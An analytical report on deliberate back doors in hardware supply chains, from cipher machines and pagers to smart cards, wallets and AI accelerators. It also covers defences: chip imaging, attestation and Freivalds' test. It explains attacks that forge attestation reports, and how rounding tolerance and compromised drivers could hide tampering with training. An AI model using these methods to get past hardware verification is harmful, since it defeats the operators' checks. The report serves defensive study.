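Spies and thieves have repeatedly hidden functions in equipment they sold or intercepted. The confirmed cases involve cipher machines, network equipment, pagers, smart cards and cryptocurrency wallets. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberately planted back door in an AI accelerator from any country. Some of the best-known accusations look weaker now than when they were first reported.

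### Three state operations

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the purchase in February 2020, using the CIA's internal history of the operation. Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries, and its owners weakened the encryption in many of those machines. Messages looked properly scrambled to the customer, but American and German codebreakers could sometimes read in seconds what would otherwise have taken them months.

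A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed later in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993, so there is no serious doubt that the back door was deliberate. The case supports two parts of the officials' argument, that a state may work through a supplier and that customers may not notice. It also suggests that a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to whether its equipment is safe, because the customers thought they were buying from a neutral country.

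The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, has tampered with equipment without owning the supplier. Edward Snowden leaked an internal NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It describes how staff diverted parcels of servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, opened them at a secret site, installed implants that would connect back to the agency, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows staff opening a box from the American manufacturer Cisco. Cisco said it had not taken part, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The evidence for the practice is strong because NSA staff described it themselves, but its scale is not public. The agency can target a single order this way, so finding no implant in one machine is little evidence that another from the same production line will arrive clean.

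On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands, including bystanders. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that a Hungarian firm had made them under licence. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that November that he had approved the operation.

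Reuters reported that the explosive was in the battery pack, between two ordinary cells, and that Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport scanners without finding anything suspicious. Hezbollah had good reason to be wary, but the scanners could not detect this change.

### The Ledger implant

Criminals appear to have used much the same method in 2026. Ledger, a company in Paris, makes small devices that store the keys to a person's cryptocurrency. During setup, the device displays 24 words that the owner can use to restore the keys if the device breaks. The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units* (2026) reports that Ledger found implants in devices sold by CryptoBilis, a reseller in Southeast Asia. The implant copies the 24 words and sends them out over the mobile phone network. It does not alter the security chip, the operating system or the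 owner's transactions.

Mark Karpelès, who once ran the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, says he bought a tampered Ledger hardware wallet in Malaysia. *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes his photographs, which appear to show a small circuit board under the screen with its own processor, antenna and mobile data chip. He says the device arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity check because its security chip was real. According to him, opening the case is the only reliable way to find the extra board.

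The implant is confirmed and was obviously deliberate. Outside researchers estimate the losses at $86 million to $93 million, but Ledger has not verified those figures. The electronics chain MediaMarkt stopped selling the devices after a customer in Germany also reported an implant, though nobody reported losing money in that case. Nobody has publicly established who built the implants or where they were added.

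Bitquery, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found that more than 80% of the drained wallets it traced had first received funds in June or later. The tampered devices may therefore have been in use for about four months before the thefts of 9 October revealed the tampering. If the attackers had only copied data, the victims would not have had that warning.

An AI server has far more room for an extra board than a pocket-sized device does. An implant with its own mobile connection would also work on a cluster that the operator had disconnected from the internet. It would need a signal inside a building full of metal racks, and its connection would probably be too slow to steal a large model's weights quickly. But it could still send out an encryption key or receive a command to shut down.

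### Secret keys in ordinary chips

None of these operations required a hidden circuit in a chip. The clearest public example of hidden access in a chip is the FM11RF08S, which the Chinese company Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. It is compatible with MIFARE Classic, a contactless card that the Dutch company NXP developed, and has protections against every known attack that needs only the card. Teuwen (2024) reports in *MIFARE Classic* that the chip also has a back door.

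A card reader normally unlocks each sector of such a card with one of two keys that the card's owner can choose. Teuwen, who works for the security company Quarkslab, sent the card a range of unusual commands and found one that accepted a different, unknown key. The card responds to a login attempt with an encrypted number, which leaks some information about the key. In his example, one response left about 537 million possible keys. But the same unknown key worked in every sector, so he compared the responses from three sectors and found that only one key fitted them all.

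That key is the same on every FM11RF08S. Anyone who knows it and has the card for a few minutes can work out all the owner's keys and copy the card. Someone in the supply chain could do it instantly, according to Quarkslab (2024). Quarkslab found Fudan's cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and many customers probably don't know whose chips they have.

A command with its own secret key is very unlikely to be an accident, but its purpose is unclear. Fudan's previous version, on sale since at least 2007, has a similar back door with a different key. That older key also opens some old cards from the German company Infineon, and NXP cards from as early as 1998. Perhaps the function began as a European manufacturer's test feature and Fudan copied it with the rest of the design. Teuwen leaves the question open. Even if so, the newer chip has a new key, so somebody presumably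 chose to keep the function in a product that Fudan advertised as more secure.

The back door would be a strange choice for an espionage programme, because MIFARE Classic was already insecure. An attacker with access to the matching card reader can always recover the keys, whoever made the card. Anyone with a card and a suitable reader can confirm that the back door exists, because Teuwen published the keys and the tools.

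A similar dispute arose in 2012 over an American chip, the ProASIC3, an FPGA from Actel, which Microsemi had bought by then. Skorobogatov (2012) says in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the chip is used in weapons, nuclear power plants and public transport. He and a colleague found a secret key that let them turn off the chip's protections, read its design or permanently damage it. No update can remove this access because it is built into the silicon.

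Someone posted a link to an early draft of the work in May 2012, and blogs soon claimed that Chinese manufacturers were putting back doors in American chips. Skorobogatov replied that he had never said so. He had told officials that the chip was made in China and that "the manufacturer" had inserted the back door, but he seems to have meant the American company.

Microsemi disputed the finding. According to SecurityWeek, it said that it checked devices before shipping to make sure the access was disabled, and that customers could choose a security setting that blocked every passcode, including the one for its internal test facility. The researchers replied that they had extracted the key in one day and that it was identical in four families of chips (Schneier, 2012, *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*). Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings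 with him and confirmed that he had found the factory test interface.

If so, the access was real and deliberate, and the American designer probably meant it for testing. An undocumented interface that opens every customer's chip with the same secret key still works as a back door, whatever its purpose. Skorobogatov had an interest in making the discovery sound alarming, because his sponsor sold the technique he had used and he was asking officials for more funding. Accelerators also need test interfaces, so the step where a manufacturer closes them off deserves attention.

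### Supermicro and the ESP32

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards from the American company Supermicro at subcontractors' factories in China, and that the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the article, the chips let attackers into the servers through the BMC, the controller for remote management.

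Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested old and new boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg published a second story in February 2021, citing more unnamed officials, and Supermicro denied it too. Bloomberg has retracted neither story, but nobody appears to have produced an altered board for independent examination.

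Joe FitzPatrick, who reviewed Eclypsium's demonstration on NVIDIA hardware for CNN in 2026, was one of the few named experts in the 2018 story. He later said he had told the reporter how such an implant could work in theory, and was uneasy that the finished story matched his examples so closely. Such an implant is feasible. Two months after the first story, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small one that interfered with the BMC on a Supermicro board. But an operation against 30 companies would have left many altered boards with many different owners. None has surfaced in eight years, which is fairly strong evidence against the story as Bloomberg told it, though weaker evidence against a small operation that targeted a few machines.

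In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a "back door" in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip from the Shanghai company Espressif that is in more than a billion devices. Tarlogic had found 29 undocumented commands, some of which could read and change the chip's memory. Other researchers objected that these commands come from the software that already controls the chip, so an attacker would normally need to have taken over the device first. Within days, Tarlogic was calling the commands a "hidden feature" instead. Espressif said that they were for testing, that they could not be used remotely on their own, and that it would offer an update to remove access to them.

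Tarlogic was right that the commands existed, and Espressif had put them there deliberately, but the suggestion that they gave an outsider a way in was not borne out. Almost any complex chip, including an accelerator, is likely to have undocumented commands. Before calling one a back door, a researcher should show who could send it and what it would let them do that they couldn't do already.

### Britain's examination of Huawei

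Britain examined equipment from the Chinese supplier Huawei at much greater length. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security problems in the products it sold to British telecoms companies. Huawei owned the centre, but staff there needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

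*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* covers the centre's work in 2019. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and the deputy chairman came from Huawei. The centre had about 40 staff and evaluated 42 products and four larger network systems that year. It found many serious vulnerabilities, including default passwords, weak cryptography, and code that let an overlong message from the public overwrite memory.

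Some of the flaws in equipment for home and office connections were so serious that British operators had to take what the board calls "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. Huawei's fix introduced another major problem, and the NCSC told the company to rewrite the code. Many circuit boards also ran an old operating system that its maker no longer fully supported. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of these circuit boards by the end of the year.

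The NCSC described these flaws as problems of basic engineering competence that "a range of actors" could exploit, and said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited them in Britain. It had reached the same conclusion about Chinese interference in the previous year's report, according to the German broadcaster DW. According to Total Telecom, a later report found "no overall improvement" in Huawei's software engineering and security over three years.

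This conclusion covers only the defects that the centre found, and does not rule out back doors. The centre had trouble even confirming that the code it read was the code in use. By the end of 2019 it had matched the source code to the installed program for eight product builds, and Huawei still treated each one as a special project. The company had also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, so the centre had to examine each version separately.

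The board could therefore offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Nine years of work by cleared specialists produced no public evidence of a back door planted in Huawei's equipment. But a back door would be easy to hide in code that bad, and a hostile state could exploit the accidental flaws without planting anything.

In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. It cited new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to replace American chips and design tools with alternatives that Britain would find harder to assess. It did not announce that it had found a back door. The centre had already begun examining redesigned products in late 2019 and expected to need more staff and skills for the hardware. Most of what it examined was software, so its experience suggests how much work a similar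 examination of Huawei's accelerators would take.

### Flaws and fakes in AI hardware

The public evidence on AI accelerators consists of unproven accusations, laboratory demonstrations, accidental flaws and fraud. The Chinese regulator published no technical finding against NVIDIA's H20, and no official or researcher appears to have published one against Huawei's Ascend chips. Eclypsium's researchers changed a model's answers on an NVIDIA platform, but they carried out the attack themselves rather than finding it in a customer's data centre.

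The most widespread flaw found recently is in the small accelerators in phones, sensors and other devices. The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* reports a May 2026 study by researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. A malicious app could make six of the seven accelerators they tested carry out operations that the app itself had no permission to perform. The accelerators work outside many of the operating system's security controls, so they did not check which app had made a request. The flaw affects more than 128 chip designs and perhaps more than 100 million devices. Because six of seven products from major vendors have the same kind of weakness, a common design mistake is a much more likely explanation than six deliberate back doors.

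High prices have also attracted counterfeiters. In June 2026 a Chinese hardware dealer who goes by Brother Zhang paid about $220 for a used NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card and found that its main chip was plastic, according to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies*. The markings implied a 2030 manufacturing date. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a better fake that reached a Russian repairman in October. Its makers had soldered a dummy chip to the board, copied the label and package, and fitted what appeared to be an older type of memory with false markings.

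A dummy chip can't spy or corrupt a model, because it does no computation. The buyer finds out as soon as the card fails to start, which is presumably why the sellers offered both cards as broken or for repair. Mislabeled cards that work are more worrying. In 2025 a technician in China found that three of the four RTX 4090s he had received for repair contained chips from slower or older models. Memory has the same problem. In 2026 representatives of G.Skill and V-Color told reporters that counterfeit modules with their brands were on sale in Chinese marketplaces, some with circuit boards that looked identical to the originals (Tom's Hardware, *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales*, 2026).

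Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, warns that counterfeit chips are getting into global distribution channels. The known cases mostly involve consumer parts from second-hand and unofficial sellers, not data-centre accelerators bought from the manufacturer. None of these counterfeits contained a known back door, but they are evidence that counterfeiters can copy a chip's package and markings well enough to deceive an experienced buyer, a skill that a spy could also use.

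### What a clean inspection is worth

The lack of a confirmed back door in an accelerator could mean that there are none, or that nobody has looked in the right way. How much weight to give it depends on how likely an inspection would be to find one. If the probability of a back door before the inspection is p, and an inspection would find an existing one with probability d, then after a clean result the probability is:

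p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values for any accelerator. Imagine 1,000 products, of which 100 have a back door, so p is 10%. An inspection with d = 20% finds 20 of the back doors. The other 80 are among the 980 products that pass, so the probability that a product that passes has a back door is 80/980, or about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%. With d = 90%, 910 products pass and 10 of them have a back door, so the probability falls to about 1%.

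The formula assumes that inspectors never mistake an innocent function for a back door, which is optimistic, as the ESP32 case shows. It also covers only one inspection. Ten independent inspections that each have a 20% chance of success would together find a back door about 89% of the time, nearly as often as the single thorough one. The many researchers who study NVIDIA's products therefore provide some reassurance, but only to the extent that their inspections are independent. If all ten inspections look only at drivers, they could all miss a back door hidden in the circuit, and the tenth clean result would add almost no evidence that there is none.

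The confirmed cases suggest that d has often been low in practice.

| Case | In use since | Public knowledge | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | Journalists obtained the CIA's internal history |
| NSA interceptions | 2010 or earlier | 2014 | Snowden leaked a document |
| Fudan's smart-card chips | 2007 or earlier | 2024 | A researcher tried undocumented commands |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Early 2024 | September 2024 | The pagers exploded |
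| Ledger wallets | Probably June 2026 or earlier | October 2026 | Thieves emptied the wallets |

Only the Fudan back door became public through technical examination, at least 17 years after the company began selling chips with one. Leaks exposed two of the other operations, and the attackers exposed two by using what they had planted. The list necessarily leaves out any back door that is still secret. But attackers chose most of these targets because a small change would achieve a great deal. Reading a government's messages or stealing a wallet's keys is much simpler than steering the training of a large model, so the cases are stronger evidence that attackers are willing to tamper with equipment than that they would do so to steer training.

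Even a perfect test may miss the back door in a targeted attack if the inspector examines the wrong machine. If an agency tampers with one server in a shipment of 10,000 and the buyer takes apart 100 at random, the chance of opening the altered one is 1%. A trojan in the design of the servers' chips would be in all 10,000, so the buyer could examine a few samples thoroughly instead.

### Evidence that officials keep secret

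Officials may withhold evidence of a back door because publishing it could reveal how an agency found it, or because the agency wants to exploit the same access itself. In the Crypto AG and NSA cases, the governments running the operations had conclusive evidence for years that outsiders lacked. In a milder example from 2019, British officials delayed telling Huawei the details of a vulnerability so that the country could assess and limit the danger first.

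The case against Huawei has relied partly on secret evidence. In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported American officials' claim that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that telecoms companies must provide for the police. The officials said they had shared the intelligence with allies, including Britain and Germany, but they published no technical details that an outsider could test. Huawei denied the claim. Later that year the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that its report contained its full analysis and needed no confidential annex. The board was therefore probably not withholding a discovery, but an intelligence agency could still have known something outside the board's remit.

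A warning based on secret evidence should persuade outsiders less if officials would be likely to issue it even without a back door. Suppose, for illustration, that p, the probability of a back door before the warning, is 10%, and that officials who knew of one would issue a warning 90% of the time. If they would also warn 60% of the time when there was no back door, to protect domestic industry or out of caution, the warning raises the probability only to about 14%. If they would warn only 10% of the time when there was none, the probability rises to 50%.

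American and Chinese officials have warned about each other's products on general grounds rather than specific findings, so the first set of numbers seems closer to the present dispute. A warning would deserve more weight if it named a component and described a mechanism, or if a country with no chip industry to protect had seen the evidence and acted on it despite some harm to its own interests. Officials could also let independent specialists with security clearance examine the evidence and publish their conclusion without the details. Britain's arrangement for Huawei came close to this, and its specialists publicly attributed the flaws they found to bad engineering.

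## Checking the hardware and its calculations

A buyer who doesn't want to rely on officials' warnings can examine the equipment for tampering or check whether its results are correct. Checking the results doesn't require knowing where an attacker might have hidden something.

### Photographing a chip

An inspector can look for changes made at the foundry by comparing the finished chip with the layout file that the designer sent there. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. One team made ten changes per chip in the design files, because finished chips can't be altered in this way, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A second team, which didn't know what the changes were or where, then had to find the mismatches between chip and design, just as it would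 if the foundry had altered the chip.

The inspectors milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the logic cells, and photographed it with a scanning electron microscope. A program then searched for logic cells where the file showed only filler ("added" cells), and for cells that looked different from others with the same label ("replaced" cells).

| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
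|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, where a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The team hoped to find the rest with a cleaner room, a better microscope and better software.

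*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, which reanalysed the same photographs in 2026, reached a less hopeful conclusion. The researchers scored each pair of cells by the share of their vias that line up. Vias are the metal connections between layers, and they appear as bright dots in the photographs. In the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cells with different functions scored a perfect 1. In each pair, one cell outputs the opposite of the other, so swapping them reverses a signal. A sharper image would not help distinguish these cells, because their dots are in the same places.

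Average similarity was about 0.36 in the three older generations and 0.50 at 28 nm, and the researchers expect it to keep rising as features shrink. NVIDIA's current accelerators are several generations newer than any of these chips.

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed, but it raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip. It still can't reliably detect a swap between two cells that look the same. To show what such a swap could do, the researchers designed a back door for Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version gave every program the highest privileges, so any program could read secrets reserved for the operating system. They didn't manufacture the altered processor. This back door has no trigger, so a simple test to check that the processor refuses forbidden requests would reveal it.

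A designer can prevent such swaps by not using the nine cell types that have a look-alike. In the researchers' test, this made the 28 nm design only 0.013% larger and raised its power use by only 0.022%. Avoiding these cells doesn't protect against a foundry that alters the chemical make-up of the transistors without changing their shape, a change that ordinary imaging doesn't show.

The size of the chip is another obstacle. The photographed part of the 28 nm chip covered just under one square millimetre, whereas NVIDIA's H100 covers 814. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph an H100, and the H100's finer features would require more detailed images. Several microscopes could share the work, but the process destroys the chip, so the buyer can only inspect a sample of the chips.

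### Why the buyer needs the design

Most buyers can't make this comparison, because the layout is among a chip company's most valuable secrets. They can still compare several chips of the same model, which might reveal a single chip that someone had altered or replaced. But if every chip contained the same trojan, they would all match.

Even with the layout, a buyer can check only the foundry's work. A trojan added by the designer would be in the layout too, so the photographs would match it. To look for one, the buyer would need the circuit's source code (the text from which design tools generate the layout) and some assurance that the layout came from that code.

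People who do have the source code are starting to get help from AI. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about hardware security from a library of 28,221 articles and runs open-source design tools on code that users upload. The researchers tried it on a small block of an encryption circuit in which they had planted a trojan. After receiving three particular bytes in a row, the trojan leaked the secret key through a status output, one bit at a time. Three random bytes would match about once in 17 million (2²⁴) attempts.

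VeriChat first converted the code into a circuit and found seven memory elements that such a block doesn't need. It then wrote a test that sent the three bytes, and the simulated circuit leaked the key. Finally, it used formal verification, which searches mathematically for any input that breaks a stated rule. Here the rule was that the status output must stay off after the three bytes. On the third attempt at phrasing the rules, the tool proved that the circuit broke this one.

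This is a useful demonstration, but an easy case. The planted code called one of its signals "trojan_armed", and a real attacker would choose a less obvious name. The seven extra memory elements stood out because the block was tiny and engineers know exactly what it should contain, which isn't true of a whole accelerator. Saha and colleagues report that 87.73% of the factual claims in VeriChat's answers were correct, but this figure comes from 40 questions about hardware security and doesn't measure how reliably VeriChat detects trojans. They planted and found only one trojan, so the rate at which it would miss them is unknown.

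Such tools would mainly help chip companies check the circuit blocks they license from others. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that nobody has yet adapted language models to securing systems built from several pieces of silicon in one package, as many new accelerators are. The survey also describes an AI system that rearranged circuits so that programs for detecting pirated designs missed them in 90% of cases. An attacker might use a similar method to hide a trojan.

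### What a signed report proves

A buyer who can't inspect the circuit can at least ask an accelerator which firmware it is running. This is called attestation, and it usually works as follows:

1. The buyer's computer sends the accelerator a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. When it starts up, the accelerator calculates a hash of each piece of firmware and combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
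3. The accelerator signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key stored in the chip.
4. The buyer's computer checks that the manufacturer has certified the key, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

If everything matches, the buyer knows that a chip with a certified key has reported running a particular version of the firmware. The check can reveal that an intruder has replaced the firmware, for example after breaking into a server's management controller. But it doesn't show that the official version is harmless, that the circuit is free of trojans, or that the chip's calculations are correct.

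Cloud companies combine attestation with encryption in what they call confidential computing. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the cloud company's own software can't read it. NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 encrypts traffic to and from the CPU, but not its own memory or the fast links between GPUs, and that the newer B100 encrypts those too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), GPUs in the B100's generation, Blackwell, release their encryption keys only after the reports from both the CPU and the GPU pass the check.

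Encrypting a server's memory should make attacks from a network card or management controller, like Eclypsium's, much harder, because the intruder would find only encrypted data. It also protects customers from a cloud company that snoops. It doesn't protect anyone from the manufacturer, which designs the encryption, writes the firmware and certifies the keys.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who can certify a key could in principle produce a valid report about any software, even without the chip. A Chinese buyer who suspects NVIDIA would therefore be relying on NVIDIA to prove its own honesty, and an American buyer of Huawei's chips would have the same problem. Some research schemes leave this problem aside, such as *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to the properties of large AI models, which assumes that the H100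 is trustworthy.

Attestation can also fail because the measurement leaves something out. If the accelerator or virtual machine doesn't hash a setting that changes how a program behaves, an attacker can change the setting and the report will still be valid. Gloria Z considers this perhaps the most likely failure.

### Forged reports

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to a server could forge reports without the manufacturer's help. In the attack, called TEE.fail, they put a device between the server's memory and its processor and recorded all the data that passed. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. SC Media explains that Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time. The researchers used the resulting patterns to extract secret keys.

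With the keys, they could sign any report. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. They could also run AI programs on NVIDIA GPUs without any protection while appearing to use confidential computing. They didn't need to break the GPU for this, because its protection depends on a secure virtual machine on the CPU.

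Intel and AMD said they don't try to defend against this kind of physical attack and had no plans to fix the vulnerability. NVIDIA's protections also don't cover some physical attacks, such as opening the package to tap the GPU's memory, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

Two further attacks followed in 2026. One, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), uses a small circuit board that makes some of the processor's writes to memory disappear. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, so it does not detect the missing write. On Intel's system, this let the researchers forge attestation reports. An attacker can install the board in a few minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier devices had to slow the memory down and were easier to notice.

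The other attack, Fabricked, needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that malicious motherboard firmware can skip two commands that should lock the processor's memory routing. The attacker can then redirect the routing so that AMD's protection never starts properly, even though the processor reports that it has. The attack worked every time. Server suppliers provide this firmware, so an untrusted supplier could use the attack against its customers. AMD has issued updates.

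Researchers at TU Dresden found a weakness in how a customer connects to an attested machine. A dishonest operator can answer the customer with a genuine report from one server and then divert the connection to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

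A GPU's secrets may not be safe from its owner. An independent researcher briefly disturbed the power supply of an NVIDIA chip during startup, which let her change fuses that are supposed to be permanent (TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*). This unlocked memory on an old cryptocurrency mining card, which has the same silicon as the A100. That chip predates NVIDIA's confidential computing, so the result doesn't show that anyone can extract the keys from a newer GPU.

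How far a developer can rely on attestation depends on who has the servers. If the developer keeps them in a guarded building, attestation is a reasonable defence against intruders who alter firmware. A developer who rents a cluster from a company it doesn't trust should give attestation reports much less weight, because that company has physical access to the servers and can also change their firmware.

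### Freivalds' test

None of these methods shows that a chip calculates correctly. Repeating every calculation on a trusted machine would, but it would double the work. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix multiplication with much less computation than repeating it. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in AI training.

Suppose an accelerator claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a vector r of random zeros and ones and compares two results:

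A(Br) and Cr

If C is correct, the two are equal. Calculating Br first and then multiplying by A avoids ever multiplying two matrices together.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the accelerator returns 51 as the last entry. With r = (1, 1):

Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)

A(Br) = (11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)

Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

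The second numbers differ, so the test detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), because the zero removes the column with the error. Of the four possible vectors, only (1, 1) and (0, 1) detect the error.

A wrong C passes the check with a probability of at most one half. If an entry in column j is wrong, changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that entry's row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. With 20 independent random vectors, a wrong C passes every check with a probability of less than one in a million.

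Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion, operations. One test takes about 6 × 8,192², or 400 million, which is about 2,700 times fewer. Running 20 tests adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

The check saves less time once the matrices have to be sent to the checker. At two bytes per number, A, B and C take up about 400 megabytes in total. An H100 can multiply A and B in just over a millisecond at its advertised speed, but would take about six milliseconds to send all three matrices to the server's CPU. An operator would therefore probably test only a random sample of the multiplications.

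The checker must also choose r after the accelerator's answer is fixed. In the example, if r were known in advance to be (1, 0), a compromised accelerator could put any numbers in the second column and still pass. For the same reason, the test shouldn't run on the suspect accelerator, where a trojan could falsify the comparison too.

This test can detect a trojan that makes the same mistake every time, even if every accelerator in the cluster has it. It doesn't rely on a repeated calculation coming out differently, as detectors for accidental faults do. The test only covers multiplication, so the checker has to repeat the other operations directly, though these usually take much less computation.

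### What rounding can hide

Freivalds' test works well with whole numbers, but AI training uses rounded ones. Even an accelerator that hasn't been tampered with will rarely match the checker's results exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance.

For example, near 50 the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.25, so each entry of C may be wrong by up to 0.125. Multiplying a row of 8,192 such entries by a random r adds up about 4,096 of them. The rounding errors mostly cancel, but the sum is typically still off by about 5. To avoid false alarms across all 8,192 rows, the checker would have to accept differences of up to about 23. An attacker could then change an entry from 50 to 60, and the test would almost always pass.

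Accelerators normally add up the products in a 32-bit format before rounding to 16 bits. Testing the 32-bit result would allow a much smaller tolerance, but the accelerator would have to send twice as much data for C.

One such change in a matrix of 67 million entries would probably have no effect. But small changes that always push the weights in the same direction could add up over 100,000 steps. A trojan would probably need the software to supply that direction, so tolerance is a greater weakness when the attacker controls the driver or compiler as well as the chip.

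### Repeating steps on another maker's hardware

The operator can also repeat whole training steps on different equipment. This requires saving the weights before and after the step, the batch of data and the random numbers. A second machine repeats the step from the same starting weights and compares its result with the saved one. If one machine uses NVIDIA's chips and the other Huawei's, the same trojan is unlikely to be in both, and the compilers and drivers will differ too.

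Repeating a random 1% of the steps adds roughly 1% to the computation and requires storage for the saved weights. Like capturing random batches of data, this is a good defence against a trojan that keeps making errors. If 500 steps are corrupt, the operator has a 99% chance of repeating at least one of them. Repeating steps is a poor defence against a single large change, because every later step is a correct calculation from the corrupted weights.

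*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for rival states to check each other's AI computing. Cankaya argues that they should give up trying to build complex chips that both sides trust, since nuclear arms control researchers attempted this for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Each side would instead repeat randomly chosen calculations on hardware it trusts, and the system would release a result only if both agreed.

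Cankaya would attach optical splitters to the network cables to record what the suspect machines did. A splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. It sends a copy of the traffic to a simple device that only calculates hashes. The owner keeps the data and must later produce whichever parts the inspectors ask for. This would provide the independent record that a compromised data loader can't falsify. But Cankaya would monitor only the cables into and out of the cluster by default, because the internal network, where accelerators exchange gradients, is faster and much more expensive to monitor. He describes an untested design, and his worked example is a request to a finished model.

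Cankaya argues that random checks can deter cheating because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must avoid being caught even once. This depends on telling an attack from an accident, and he acknowledges that a mismatch could come from a cosmic ray or a bug. A match, in turn, shows only that the calculation was right. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that recomputation doesn't reveal which physical chip did the work.

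### Getting two machines to agree

Different chips add numbers in different orders, so repeated training steps also need a tolerance, unless the software makes the results identical.

Verde, a system from 2025, fixes the order of the additions and uses 32-bit numbers. According to Cankaya, it produced results identical to the last bit when running language models on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Two suppliers each do the whole job, and if their final results differ, a referee compares their saved results halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step that differs. The referee then finds the first differing operation within that step and repeats only that operation. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one supplier is honest, but pays for the training twice.

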